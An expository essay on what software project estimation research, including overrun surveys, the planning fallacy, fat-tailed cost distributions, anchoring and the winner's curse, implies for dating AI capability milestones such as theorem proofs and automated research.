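# What software project estimation research implies for forecasting AI capability milestones

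## What do a software estimate and an AI milestone forecast each predict?

Software project estimation predicts how much work, money and time a piece of software will take to build. Researchers have compared such predictions with outcomes for decades. Forecasting what artificial intelligence will be able to do is a younger practice, in which survey researchers, prediction platforms and AI companies put dates on capability milestones. A capability milestone is a specified thing that an AI system can do, such as reach a given score on a test or prove a given theorem. People make plans around the dates that both practices produce. Software estimation has thousands of finished cases to learn from, but AI forecasting has few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists the lack of resolved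 forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Whether AI forecasters can learn from the software cases depends first on what each practice predicts.

### Estimates, targets and commitments

A software estimate can predict effort, cost or schedule. Effort is the amount of work, which firms usually count in person-hours or person-months. Cost depends largely on effort, because salaries make up most of the bill. Schedule is calendar time. Waiting three months for a customer's decision adds three months to a project's schedule but hardly any effort. In *Time Predictions*, a book on how people judge the time that work will take, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) also distinguish the number of days a task lasts from the date it ends, though they focus mainly on the amount of work. AI milestone forecasters predict when something will happen and seldom predict effort, so the software evidence on schedules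 is the most directly comparable.

*Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* distinguishes estimates from targets and commitments. McConnell defines an estimate as a prediction of a project's length or cost. A target is something the business would like, such as having a new version ready to show at a trade fair in May, and it may not be achievable. A commitment is a promise to deliver stated functions, at a stated quality, by a stated date. It may be more ambitious or more cautious than the estimate it is based on. McConnell observes that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment, or a plan for hitting a target.

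Even people who mean to predict may be predicting different things. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) treats the effort a project might need as a probability distribution. The most likely effort is the peak of the curve. Planned effort typically adds an allowance for things going wrong, and a budget also contains a risk buffer. In one Norwegian company, projects with estimates of most likely effort overran by 11% on average, while projects whose estimates contained a buffer used 8% less effort than estimated. With the buffers removed, the second group also overran by about 10%, so the estimators in both groups were about equally accurate and only the meaning of their estimates differed.

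Few writers distinguish these meanings. Grimstad and colleagues reviewed eight textbooks and 23 research papers, and judged that only one textbook and two papers used the terms precisely enough. After two of these researchers surveyed Norwegian software projects, the country's largest morning newspaper reported on its front page that government IT projects overran by six billion kroner a year, and members of parliament cited the figure as evidence of waste. But the survey had measured overruns against the contractors' estimates of most likely effort, and had no data on budgets. Anyone who scores AI forecasts can make the same mistake by treating a company's goal and a panel's median forecast as the same kind of prediction because both are recorded as dates.

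Overrun is the amount by which actual effort, cost or time exceeds the estimate, usually given as a percentage of the estimate. Suppose a team estimates that a payroll program will be finished in 10 months and take 50 person-months of work, but it is finished in 15 months and takes 60 person-months. The effort overrun is 20% and the schedule overrun is 50%. The time ratio is actual time divided by predicted time, both counted from the day of the prediction. In this example it is 15 / 10, or 1.5. The ratio is above 1 when the result comes late and below 1 when it comes early.

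For a project estimated on its first day, the time ratio gives the same information as the schedule overrun. It is more useful for AI milestones, which have no agreed first day of work, because it is measured from the date of the forecast. The ratio also accounts for how far ahead the forecaster was looking. An event that arrives a year late has a time ratio of 2 if the forecaster expected it in one year, and 1.1 if the forecaster expected it in ten.

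### The planning fallacy

Software projects overrun more often than they finish early, and the best-known psychological explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar past tasks did. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the standard example, which comes from his own work. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and none exceeded two and a half.

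Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that all the finishers he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He ranked the current team slightly below average. Fox had known these histories when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it fell within the same optimistic range as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, a time ratio of about 4, but no school ever used it.

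Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of predicting. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case at hand, here the number of chapters and the time the first two had taken. A forecaster taking the outside view works from how similar cases turned out. Those cases are the reference class, and their record supplies a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case at hand. Kahneman calls the close fit between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. He argues that a team looking only at its own plan cannot list the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that will delay it, whereas the histories of other teams already include such delays. The forecast then depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and the right choice for an AI milestone is far from obvious. Past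 software projects, past AI milestones and past scientific discoveries are all candidates.

Not all projects run late. In *Planning for the planning fallacy*, Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012) analyzed two datasets covering some 4,000 public and private projects of many types in the United States and the United Kingdom. Practically every project in the first dataset went over budget. The second had only small time overruns and little sign of the fallacy in cost or duration. They concluded that the fallacy may not be universal, and that cognitive bias may not be the only cause where it does appear. They use "planning fallacy" to mean the outcome, in which projects promise too much and deliver too little. The narrower, psychological sense, in which forecasters ignore the record of similar cases, is more useful for AI because a forecast date can turn out wrong even when the forecaster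 ignored no such record.

### Three kinds of AI milestone

Some milestones are scores on a fixed test, such as LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems sorted by difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems by 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%. The problems, the marking and the threshold for such a test can all be written down before anyone makes a forecast. But Sarma and colleagues warn that test questions leak into training data, which can raise scores without an improvement in ability, and that leading tests often stop separating good systems from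 better ones within two years of release.

Other milestones are named achievements, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it, working with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

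Even a proof can be hard to date as a milestone, because much depends on the forecast's wording. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. A question on the forecasting platform Metaculus (2024), open since October 2024, concerns the date on which an AI system, "operating independently", will settle one of these problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median answer of December 2035. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* had a looser version, which required AI only to "solve or substantially assist in solving" such a problem. Alpöge's proof easily meets the looser wording. As it stands, it does not meet the Metaculus wording, because a mathematician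 worked with the system and released computer code instead of a conventional paper.

Even the date of a proof can be disputed. In September 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in readable form. Two forecasters could therefore give dates years apart for the same theorem if one meant the Lean date and the other meant the journal date.

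The most loosely defined milestones concern the ability to do a job, or all jobs. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as systems that perform most economically valuable work at least as well as humans do. A related term, high-level machine intelligence, means machines that outperform humans at every task. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". These dates are 69 years apart, although the two terms sound nearly synonymous to a newcomer. Sarma and colleagues add that reframing the survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. An error of that size would be larger than most corrections borrowed from software estimation.

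OpenAI's goals for automating research are a smaller and more recent example. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, chief executive Sam Altman announced in autumn 2025 that the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

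### Agreed work and first successes

A software estimator predicts how long a known team will take to do work that somebody has agreed to pay for. The estimator can ask who is on the team, break the work into parts and look up how long similar parts took. The estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on whether a rival firm ships a similar product first. A milestone forecaster usually predicts when anyone will first succeed, including groups the forecaster has never heard of and people using methods nobody has invented yet.

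OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November, on the same day as the Riemann announcement. A forecast of the first solution would be checked against the September date, while an estimate for Alpöge and Buckmaster's own project would be checked against the November date. When several teams work on the same problem, the first success comes at the earliest of their finishing dates. This may make milestones arrive sooner, an effect that has no equivalent in a single project.

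Another difference is that a software project's scope can change after the estimate is made. A team that is running late can deliver less. Grimstad and colleagues describe a project with about 40 people, five live systems to change and a deadline the customer would not move. Changes to one of the systems came in two weeks late and delayed everything that depended on them. The team still delivered every function on time by cutting the testing, so an outside survey would have recorded no schedule overrun. Scope can also grow. Another project in their data had an effort overrun of 50%, which shrank to 10% once they allowed for functions added along the way. Published overruns therefore reflect both prediction errors and changes to the work being predicted. A milestone's definition, by contrast, is supposed to stay fixed from the forecast to the outcome, and a system that falls just short of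 the threshold has not reached the milestone.

Milestone forecasters also treat failure differently from project estimators. Kahneman admits that his team had never considered that it might not finish, and a typical software estimate is a single number with no allowance for cancellation. The Metaculus forecasters put about 7% on a date after January 2070, so their answer already includes the chance that the event is very remote or never comes. The planning fallacy also concerns people's predictions about their own tasks, whereas people who forecast a theorem as outsiders have no plan of their own to be optimistic about.

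The contrast is weaker when the milestone is a company's own planned project. The date for OpenAI's research intern was set in advance by the people responsible for building it. In McConnell's terms, the date was a target but not a commitment, since Altman said at the time, "We may totally fail at this goal". It is harder to tell whether it was also an estimate, i.e., what the company thought most likely. OpenAI also partly controlled the scope, since it wrote the definition and judged whether its system met it. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks worth four to eight hours of human work had involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows this because it includes the words "under human direction". None of this is evidence that OpenAI lowered its standard, but an outsider would have as much difficulty detecting a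 lower standard as the Norwegian customer would have had in noticing the missing tests.

A manager who knows that software projects often overrun their estimates will plan for more than 12 months when given a 12-month estimate. If the same manager reads a forecast that an AI system will reach some milestone in 12 months, should the manager assume a later date, the same date or an earlier one? And should it matter whether the forecast came from an outside observer or from the company building the system?

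## How far do software projects overrun?

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60–80% of projects overrun their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in effort and cost is probably 30–40%. Projects seldom finish early. In the oldest survey, which covered 72 projects at 23 large American organizations, 65% finished late and 4% early.

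These figures are rough. None of the surveys used a random sample, and response rates ranged from about 23% to 51%. Managers often reported on their own projects, which may have led them to understate the overruns. The surveys also had mixed results on whether larger projects overrun more often. In a Dutch survey, 28% of all projects overran by at least 10%, compared with 55% of those that took more than 200 person-months. In the American survey, overruns were equally common among small, medium and large projects.

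### The CHAOS reports

One of the ten surveys, the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, an American consultancy, gave a much larger figure. It collected 365 responses, and Moløkken and Jørgensen put its average cost overrun at 89%. Many people quote it as 189%. If a project is estimated at $1 million, an 89% overrun brings the cost to $1.89 million, which is 189% of the estimate, while a 189% overrun brings it to $2.89 million. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken, 2006) showed that Standish's own publications contained both versions and were inconsistent about whether the figure included cancelled projects. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown of projects by size of overrun, they got about 89%. They also sampled 50 web documents that cited the result. Half gave an overrun of 189%, and the other half used wording that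 implied 89%.

Even 89% is far above the other surveys. Jørgensen and Moløkken could only suggest reasons, because Standish would not explain how it had chosen its projects, saying that this would be like giving away its business. One possible reason is that Standish had asked executives to "share failure stories". Another is that the questionnaire seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget, so respondents may have had to enter them as small overruns. Standish's later surveys gave average overruns of 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998, 45% for 2000 and 43% for 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that the industry had improved so fast, and suggested that the samples had become more representative. According to InfoQ, Standish was also concerned about the first drop and left the 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated. Its founder, Jim Johnson, later pointed to changes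 in software development during those years.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected to Standish's definition of success. A project succeeded only if it delivered the promised functions on time and within budget, so the success rate measured whether projects met their estimates, not whether the software was useful. The definition penalized overruns but not padded estimates, so a firm that doubled all its estimates would have scored well. Eveleens and Verhoef argue that managing by this definition corrupts good estimating.

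The inflated average also had practical effects. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, a 146% overrun. A report on its performance called this not that bad, because the industry average was supposedly 189%. An article in Communications of the ACM observed that most papers announcing a software crisis cite this one Standish study as evidence.

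Some surveys instead understate overruns. In *Double Whammy* (2013), Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a survey of 412 project managers in which the reasonable expectation was an overrun of about 7% for two in three projects. They suspect that the survey's design encouraged managers to view their projects favorably. The 30–40% range is a better starting point than either extreme because it rests on several surveys with published methods.

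### Typical projects and extreme ones

When the average overrun is a third, the typical project may overrun by less, because a few very bad projects can pull the mean far above the median. For the 72 American projects, Moløkken and Jørgensen list a median cost overrun of 34%. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists a mean of 67% for the same survey, in which the worst project overran by more than 500%.

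*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. One project in six was an extreme case, with an average overrun of 200%. One-sixth of 200% is 33%, which exceeds the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. They report that the typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than expected. But 18% overran their budgets by more than 25%, compared with the fewer than 1% expected under a normal distribution (bell curve), the benchmark they use. The median cost overrun among those 18% was 130%.

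The "typical" figures of 0% and 24% are medians for only the projects that Budzier and Flyvbjerg class as normal. They estimate that a new project has a 31% chance of being normal and a 51% chance of becoming "starved". Starved projects lost an average of 75% of their budgets to cuts, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg give no schedule figure for them.

The largest dataset, published by Flyvbjerg and colleagues in 2022, covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies. The researchers had both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The largest ratio, 280, was for a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

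The researchers fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. Under a power law, the share of projects beyond a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold doubles. In their fit, the density of projects at a cost ratio x is proportional to x^(−α), with a best estimate of 2.3 for α. Integrating this density shows that the share of projects above x is proportional to x^(−1.3). The 1.3 is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means more extreme cases. Among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the fit implies that 41% cost more than four times the estimate and 16% more than eight times.

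The tail exponent also determines whether the distribution has a finite average. Suppose we group the projects into bands, from 2 to 4 times the estimate, from 4 to 8 times, and so on, so that the ratios double from each band to the next. With an exponent of 1.3, the number of projects falls by a factor of about 2.5 from each band to the next, so each band adds less to the average than the one before and the total stays finite. With an exponent of 0.8, the number falls by a factor of only 1.7, so each band adds more than the one before and the total grows without limit. Any sample from such a distribution still has an average, but it tends to rise as the sample grows, because eventually a new extreme case outweighs all the earlier ones.

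With a tail exponent of 1.3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and state that the average cost overrun for IT projects "does not exist". Their basis is that α falls below 2, which means a tail exponent below 1, when they start the fit anywhere from 7.1 to 18.8 times the estimate. This is weaker evidence than the main fit, by which only about a hundred projects lie beyond 7.1, and the estimate of α is no longer below 2 for cut-offs above 18.8. A cautious reading is that the mean of 1.8 is unreliable and that a larger sample would probably contain a worse case. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the expected maximum grows with the number of projects raised to the power 0.77, so a sample ten times as large should have a maximum about six times as large.

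*Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the original paper's figure of 26.5% for the tail covers only projects that overran. Of all 4,677 IT projects, 1,870 (40%) overran, and 495 (10.6%) were in the tail, meaning they cost more than twice their estimate. The 40% overrun rate is well below the 60–80% in the older surveys.

### Schedule overruns

Most of this evidence is about cost, but AI milestone forecasters predict dates. The table shows the available schedule results, converted to time ratios. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected several of these results in their review of earlier studies.

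| Projects | Time ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 72 projects at 23 American organizations | 1.22 (mean) | Moløkken and Jørgensen |
| 89 in-house applications at 89 firms | 1.23 (mean) | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Projects using a sequential method, in a sample of 42 projects | 1.15 (mean) | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Projects using a flexible method, in the same sample | 1.10 (mean) | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
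| 106 projects at one company | 2.0 (mean) | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Public-sector projects classed as normal | 1.24 (median) | Budzier and Flyvbjerg |
| Public-sector projects with extreme cost overruns | 1.41 (median) | Budzier and Flyvbjerg |

Apart from the one company with a mean of 2.0, ordinary projects have ratios between 1.1 and 1.25. Based on these ratios, the manager with a 12-month estimate should plan for 13 to 15 months and allow for a small chance of a much longer overrun. Even the public projects with extreme cost overruns, which cost 130% more than planned, were only 41% late at the median.

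Schedules also have a thinner tail than costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the planned and actual durations of 962 projects and estimated α at 3.3 for those more than 8% late. This corresponds to a tail exponent of 2.3, so the mean and variance are both finite. The fit still implies that about a quarter of those late projects took more than twice as long as planned.

### Why accurate estimates can add up to a late project

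The median cost ratio of 1.0 suggests that estimators are about as likely to guess too high as too low. Their plans can still be too optimistic, because a task estimated at one week can finish at most a week early but can run late by any amount. Bernhardsson's *Why software projects take longer than you think* gives the example of a one-week estimate for a task that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The estimate matches the median, but the mean is 7/6 of a week, or about 1.17 weeks.

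In Bernhardsson's general model, the ratio of actual to estimated time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation, sigma, measures how uncertain the task is. If the curve is centered on zero, the median ratio is 1 and the mean ratio is e^(sigma²/2), which is about 1.65 when sigma is 1.

Suppose a project consists of five such tasks, one after another, each with a median of one week and a sigma of 1. A planner who adds up the five medians gets five weeks. Means can be added this way but medians can't, so the expected total is 5 × 1.65, or about 8.2 weeks. The median total is about seven weeks, and if the tasks are independent, the project has only about a one-in-four chance of finishing within five. The planner's total is too low because it adds medians, even though none of the individual estimates was biased.

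The chance of finishing on time also depends on how the tasks are arranged. If the five tasks run in parallel and the project needs all of them, the chance of finishing within a week is 1 in 32. If five teams are racing and only one needs to succeed, the chance that at least one finishes within the week is 31 in 32. Adding up median durations for the steps to an AI milestone will therefore tend to give too early a date, and considering only a single team's prospects may give too late a date.

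Bernhardsson compared his model with a dataset of estimated and actual task times that he found online. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, and the mean was 1.81. A lognormal distribution with those values has a sigma of about 1.09, so the sigma of 1 in the example is realistic. The model fits extreme cases less well. With a sigma of 1.09, 1% of tasks should take more than about 13 times their estimate. Bernhardsson got a better fit by letting sigma vary from task to task, and in that version the worst 1% of tasks take more than 32 times their estimate.

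Bernhardsson's better-fitting version also implies an infinite mean, because he fitted a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails, to the logarithms of the ratios. Any t-distribution for the logarithms gives an infinite mean for the ratios themselves, whatever the data. Bernhardsson warns that his result rests on one dataset, which may not represent software development in general. He also fitted the curve only to tasks with estimates of more than seven hours.

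Two larger sets of task records support only part of Bernhardsson's account. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) covers about 10,000 estimates that 22 developers made over ten years at Cullum's software company. Tasks estimated at one hour took a median of one hour and a mean of about 1.4 hours, as Bernhardsson's model would predict, but tasks estimated at 100 hours took only 63 hours on average. Cullum says developers who had faced angry clients learned to add a margin of 5–20%.

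Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, found a similar pattern in 61,817 tasks from 45 projects. In their fitted equation, the actual time in minutes is 1.5 times the estimate raised to the power 0.85, so an estimate of ten hours corresponds to a little under six hours of work. Part of this pattern is statistical, because the largest estimates include many that were too large by mistake. Even so, the results show that software estimates do not always have a mean above the median, and that estimators with a reason to be cautious can reverse the usual bias. The results concern hours of work on single tasks, so a project can still finish late if people wait between tasks or discover work nobody had listed.

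### What the records leave out

Most datasets contain only finished work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded terminated projects because organizations seldom record their final figures, and expected that including them would make the results worse. Jones and Nichols had no records of tasks that nobody worked on, some of which the teams had probably cancelled. Many cases may be missing. InfoQ reports that failures made up 31% of projects in Standish's 1994 survey and 40% two years later, although these figures have the same problems as Standish's overrun figures.

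Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a project that such a dataset would miss. In 1996, the UK's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract for a new way to pay benefits through 20,000 post offices. By the end of that year, they had extended the time for system development from seven months to twelve. They abandoned the project in 1999, when it was forecast to finish three years late and 30% over budget. Even if they had finished it, an analyst who measured the delay against the twelve-month plan would have recorded a smaller one than an analyst who used the original plan.

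Reduced scope can hide overruns, just as the missing tests do in Grimstad and colleagues' example. If the record covers only money, a project starved of resources that spends a quarter of its budget looks like a large saving, even if it delivered little of what the agency wanted. Evidence on how many of the planned functions projects deliver is poor. In the 1984 American survey, managers said that 72% of users were satisfied with what they got, whereas Standish claimed that only 7.3% of projects delivered everything in the original specification. None of the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed asked the users themselves.

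Many estimates never reach researchers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms, of which 29 agreed to share data, and they accepted only firms that formally tracked their estimates and results. Such firms probably manage projects better than most. The researchers used the estimate in the final business case, which followed negotiation within the organization, so their data exclude any earlier, more optimistic figures.

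### Has accuracy improved?

There is little sign that software overruns have shrunk over time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of cost overruns from 2002 to 2014. Kula, Greuter and colleagues (2022) write in *Factors Affecting On-Time Delivery in Large-Scale Agile Software Development* that the average overrun of about 30% does not seem to have fallen since the 1980s. They add that around half of agile projects, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise the plan as they go, exceed their effort estimates by 25% or more. They base both claims on earlier studies, not new measurements.

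The newest measurements come from the Dutch bank ING. In *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects* (2023), Kula, Greuter and colleagues analyzed 4,040 "epics" from between January 2017 and January 2022. Epics are large pieces of functionality that usually take ING's teams three to twelve months. The teams delivered 42% of them on time, and the longest delay was 83% of the planned duration. The researchers sorted the epics into four groups by how their delays developed, and the groups' median delays ranged from 9% to 23%. The largest group, with 44% of the epics, stayed on schedule until the last few of ten checkpoints and then slipped, so a project that was on time at the halfway point could still finish late.

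These delays are shorter than the traditional 30%, but data from a single company can't show that the industry has improved. The researchers also started with 7,463 epics and removed any that were unfinished, had fewer than ten work cycles, or had a delay more than two standard deviations from the mean. The last step removes the extreme cases that make up a fat tail. The records end in January 2022, before AI agents were writing much of the code, so they can't show whether software estimates have become more or less accurate since then.

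## Why do engineers underestimate?

Engineers can underestimate because of how they think about a task, how their organizations choose between estimates, or what people gain from a low estimate. Each cause depends on certain conditions, so only some will affect people who forecast AI milestones.

### Planning for a smooth course

The classic experiments on the planning fallacy used students. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) surveyed 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their honors theses. Each student predicted a submission date, then gave a second date assuming everything went as well as possible and a third assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The 33 students who finished before the records closed took 55.5 days on average. Their initial predictions had averaged 33.9 days, which gives a time ratio of about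 1.6. Even the worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer than others generally did.

In another experiment, 78 students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past experience. The students could remember being late with earlier work, but they explained it away by giving more temporary and more specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness.

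Buehler and colleagues then tested whether reminding people of their record would help. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. Students who got no reminder predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Students who first described when they had finished similar assignments did little better, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group described their past assignments, worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. But their individual predictions still missed by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8 days for students with no reminder, because more of them now finished earlier than they had predicted.

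The tutorial took only about an hour, so misjudging the amount of work can't explain why students finished it a day later than they expected. They misjudged when they would get around to it.

This cause applies only to forecasters who have a plan for doing the work, as an AI company does for its own system and outsiders mostly do not. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, and the observers relied more on past experience and gave dates that were too late. In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen concludes from psychological research that optimism increases with control over the work, though he found no study that had tested this on software estimates.

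Working as a team does not seem to help. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies by Buehler and others in which groups of business students were even more optimistic than individuals. Experience may help more. In a thesis on time estimates, Thomas found that people who had already done all or much of a task estimated its duration more accurately, which suggests they do take past performance into account.

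### Forgotten steps

An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out some of the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that larger projects have more parts to forget. Listing the sub-tasks and estimating each one to avoid this has had mixed results. In one experiment with an office task, estimates of the whole task were 13% too low in one group and 26% too low in another. When people estimated the parts separately, the totals were 0% and 8% too low. In a study of software development, however, estimates built up from parts were higher than estimates of whole tasks but less accurate.

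One reason engineers may underestimate is that listing a project's steps draws their attention away from past projects. Jørgensen, in *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, transcribed the discussions of seven estimation teams at an IT consultancy in Norway. Each team estimated two projects. When the teams estimated a project as a whole, they spent 19% of the discussion looking for similar projects. When they divided the work into activities and estimated each one, they spent no time on this, so they gave up the outside view, though they may have forgotten fewer steps.

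Expertise can make steps easier to overlook. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which pianists predicted how long they would take to play pieces from their own sheet music. The predictions were 48% too long for recently learned pieces and 19% too short for extremely well-learned ones. Beginners and players with 11 years of experience showed the same pattern. This is probably because people remember familiar work in a few large chunks and overlook the details.

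A forecaster who dates an AI milestone by imagining the necessary steps and adding up their durations can make this error. The forecaster may also miss steps that nobody could have listed, because the method doesn't exist yet.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. Jørgensen's review describes a study in which he and Dag Sjøberg had software estimators revise an early estimate based on very little information. The early figure strongly influenced the new estimates even though the researchers had told the estimators not to use it. A customer's stated expectation can have a similar effect. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen add that warning people about misleading information does not help much, and that people are often surprised to learn the information has affected them.

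Some estimators know about the danger. In one transcribed discussion, a project leader asked the developer to go first: "If I say what I think, you will only think the same." The developer suggested three or four days for a simple job, and the leader replied that he had thought of 40 hours. They agreed after checking whether the figure was for each job or for all of them. In about 80% of the discussions where Jørgensen's teams estimated the work, they didn't describe where the number came from. When estimators can't explain how they reached a figure, neither they nor a reviewer can easily tell whether an anchor produced it.

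An anchor can pull an estimate up or down. It leads to underestimation when the first number an engineer sees is low, as the figure a customer hopes for or a manager sets as a target often is. A company's goal or another panel's median can likewise anchor a forecaster who reads it before predicting when AI will reach a milestone. If many forecasters have read the same figure, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

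### Choosing the lowest bid

Estimates can be right on average and still be too low for the projects that go ahead, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose ten painters bid to paint a house, and the job would take any of them 100 hours. Each painter is equally likely to estimate 80, 100 or 120 hours, so their estimates are right on average. A customer who asks only one painter has a one in three chance of getting an 80-hour estimate. Asking all ten and picking the lowest raises that chance to 98%, so the job will almost always overrun its estimate by 25%.

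Software bids vary far more than in this example. When 35 companies bid for the same project, the highest bid was almost 30 times the lowest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that the 17 companies that had taken part in a preliminary study of the project bid about 70% more than the companies that knew less about it. Companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60% more than those without. A customer who picks the lowest bid is therefore likely to get an inexperienced supplier as well as an optimistic estimate.

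A low bid can also come from a very good supplier. In another study, seven companies bid for a project and all seven then built it. The company with the lowest time estimate, only 18% of the median, finished on time, used the hours it had predicted, and delivered good quality. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that a company add about 15% to its estimate for a typical software project with five to ten bidders, to compensate for the winner's curse.

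The same selection happens without bidding, because people are more likely to start a project that looks quick. They never find out how long the projects they didn't start would have taken, so the record contains too many optimistic estimates.

This cause applies only when someone picks an estimate because it is low. Researchers who take the median of a survey don't do that, but readers may do something similar when they choose which forecasters to listen to. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an economist who became famous for predicting unusually high inflation, a forecast he based partly on a visit to a company that sold jeans for $250. His later forecasts were among the least accurate. Forecasters who correctly predict large changes tend to have poor records overall, because they react strongly to a few signs. If the public mostly hears predicted dates for AI milestones from people known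 for one dramatic correct prediction, it may get worse forecasts than a random sample of forecasters would give.

### Deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg has argued that most cost overruns on large public works happen because people deliberately give low estimates they don't believe, not because they make honest errors. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen quote a transportation planner who said that planners often know the real costs but that politicians and private companies "know that high costs reduce the chances of national funding".

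The first estimate for the 1994 Winter Olympics in Lillehammer, Norway, was about €100 million, and the games cost close to €1 billion. The estimate came from the county of Lillehammer, which had an incentive to estimate low because it would receive most of the benefits and pay little of the cost.

Intent is hard to prove, but researchers can look at when the estimates were too low. In a report on 31 large Norwegian road projects, the average cost overrun was 0% against the budgets set when work began, but 53% against the earlier figures parliament had used to decide whether to build the roads. Estimates that were too low mainly before approval fit the deception account, but they also fit the winner's curse, since parliament may have approved the roads that happened to look cheap. Changes to some of the roads after approval may also explain part of the gap.

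There is little evidence on how much deception contributes to low estimates in software. In one small survey of IT professionals, 66% said they had lied about estimates of cost or time. In another small study, IT professionals thought outright distortion was rare but that managers commonly demanded lower estimates without saying how to reduce the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that deception certainly happens, but that nobody has shown it to be the main cause of low time estimates.

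Incentives can also lower an estimate without anybody lying. In an origami experiment, some participants could earn money for being among the fastest. They predicted shorter times than participants who weren't offered the reward, but took about as long.

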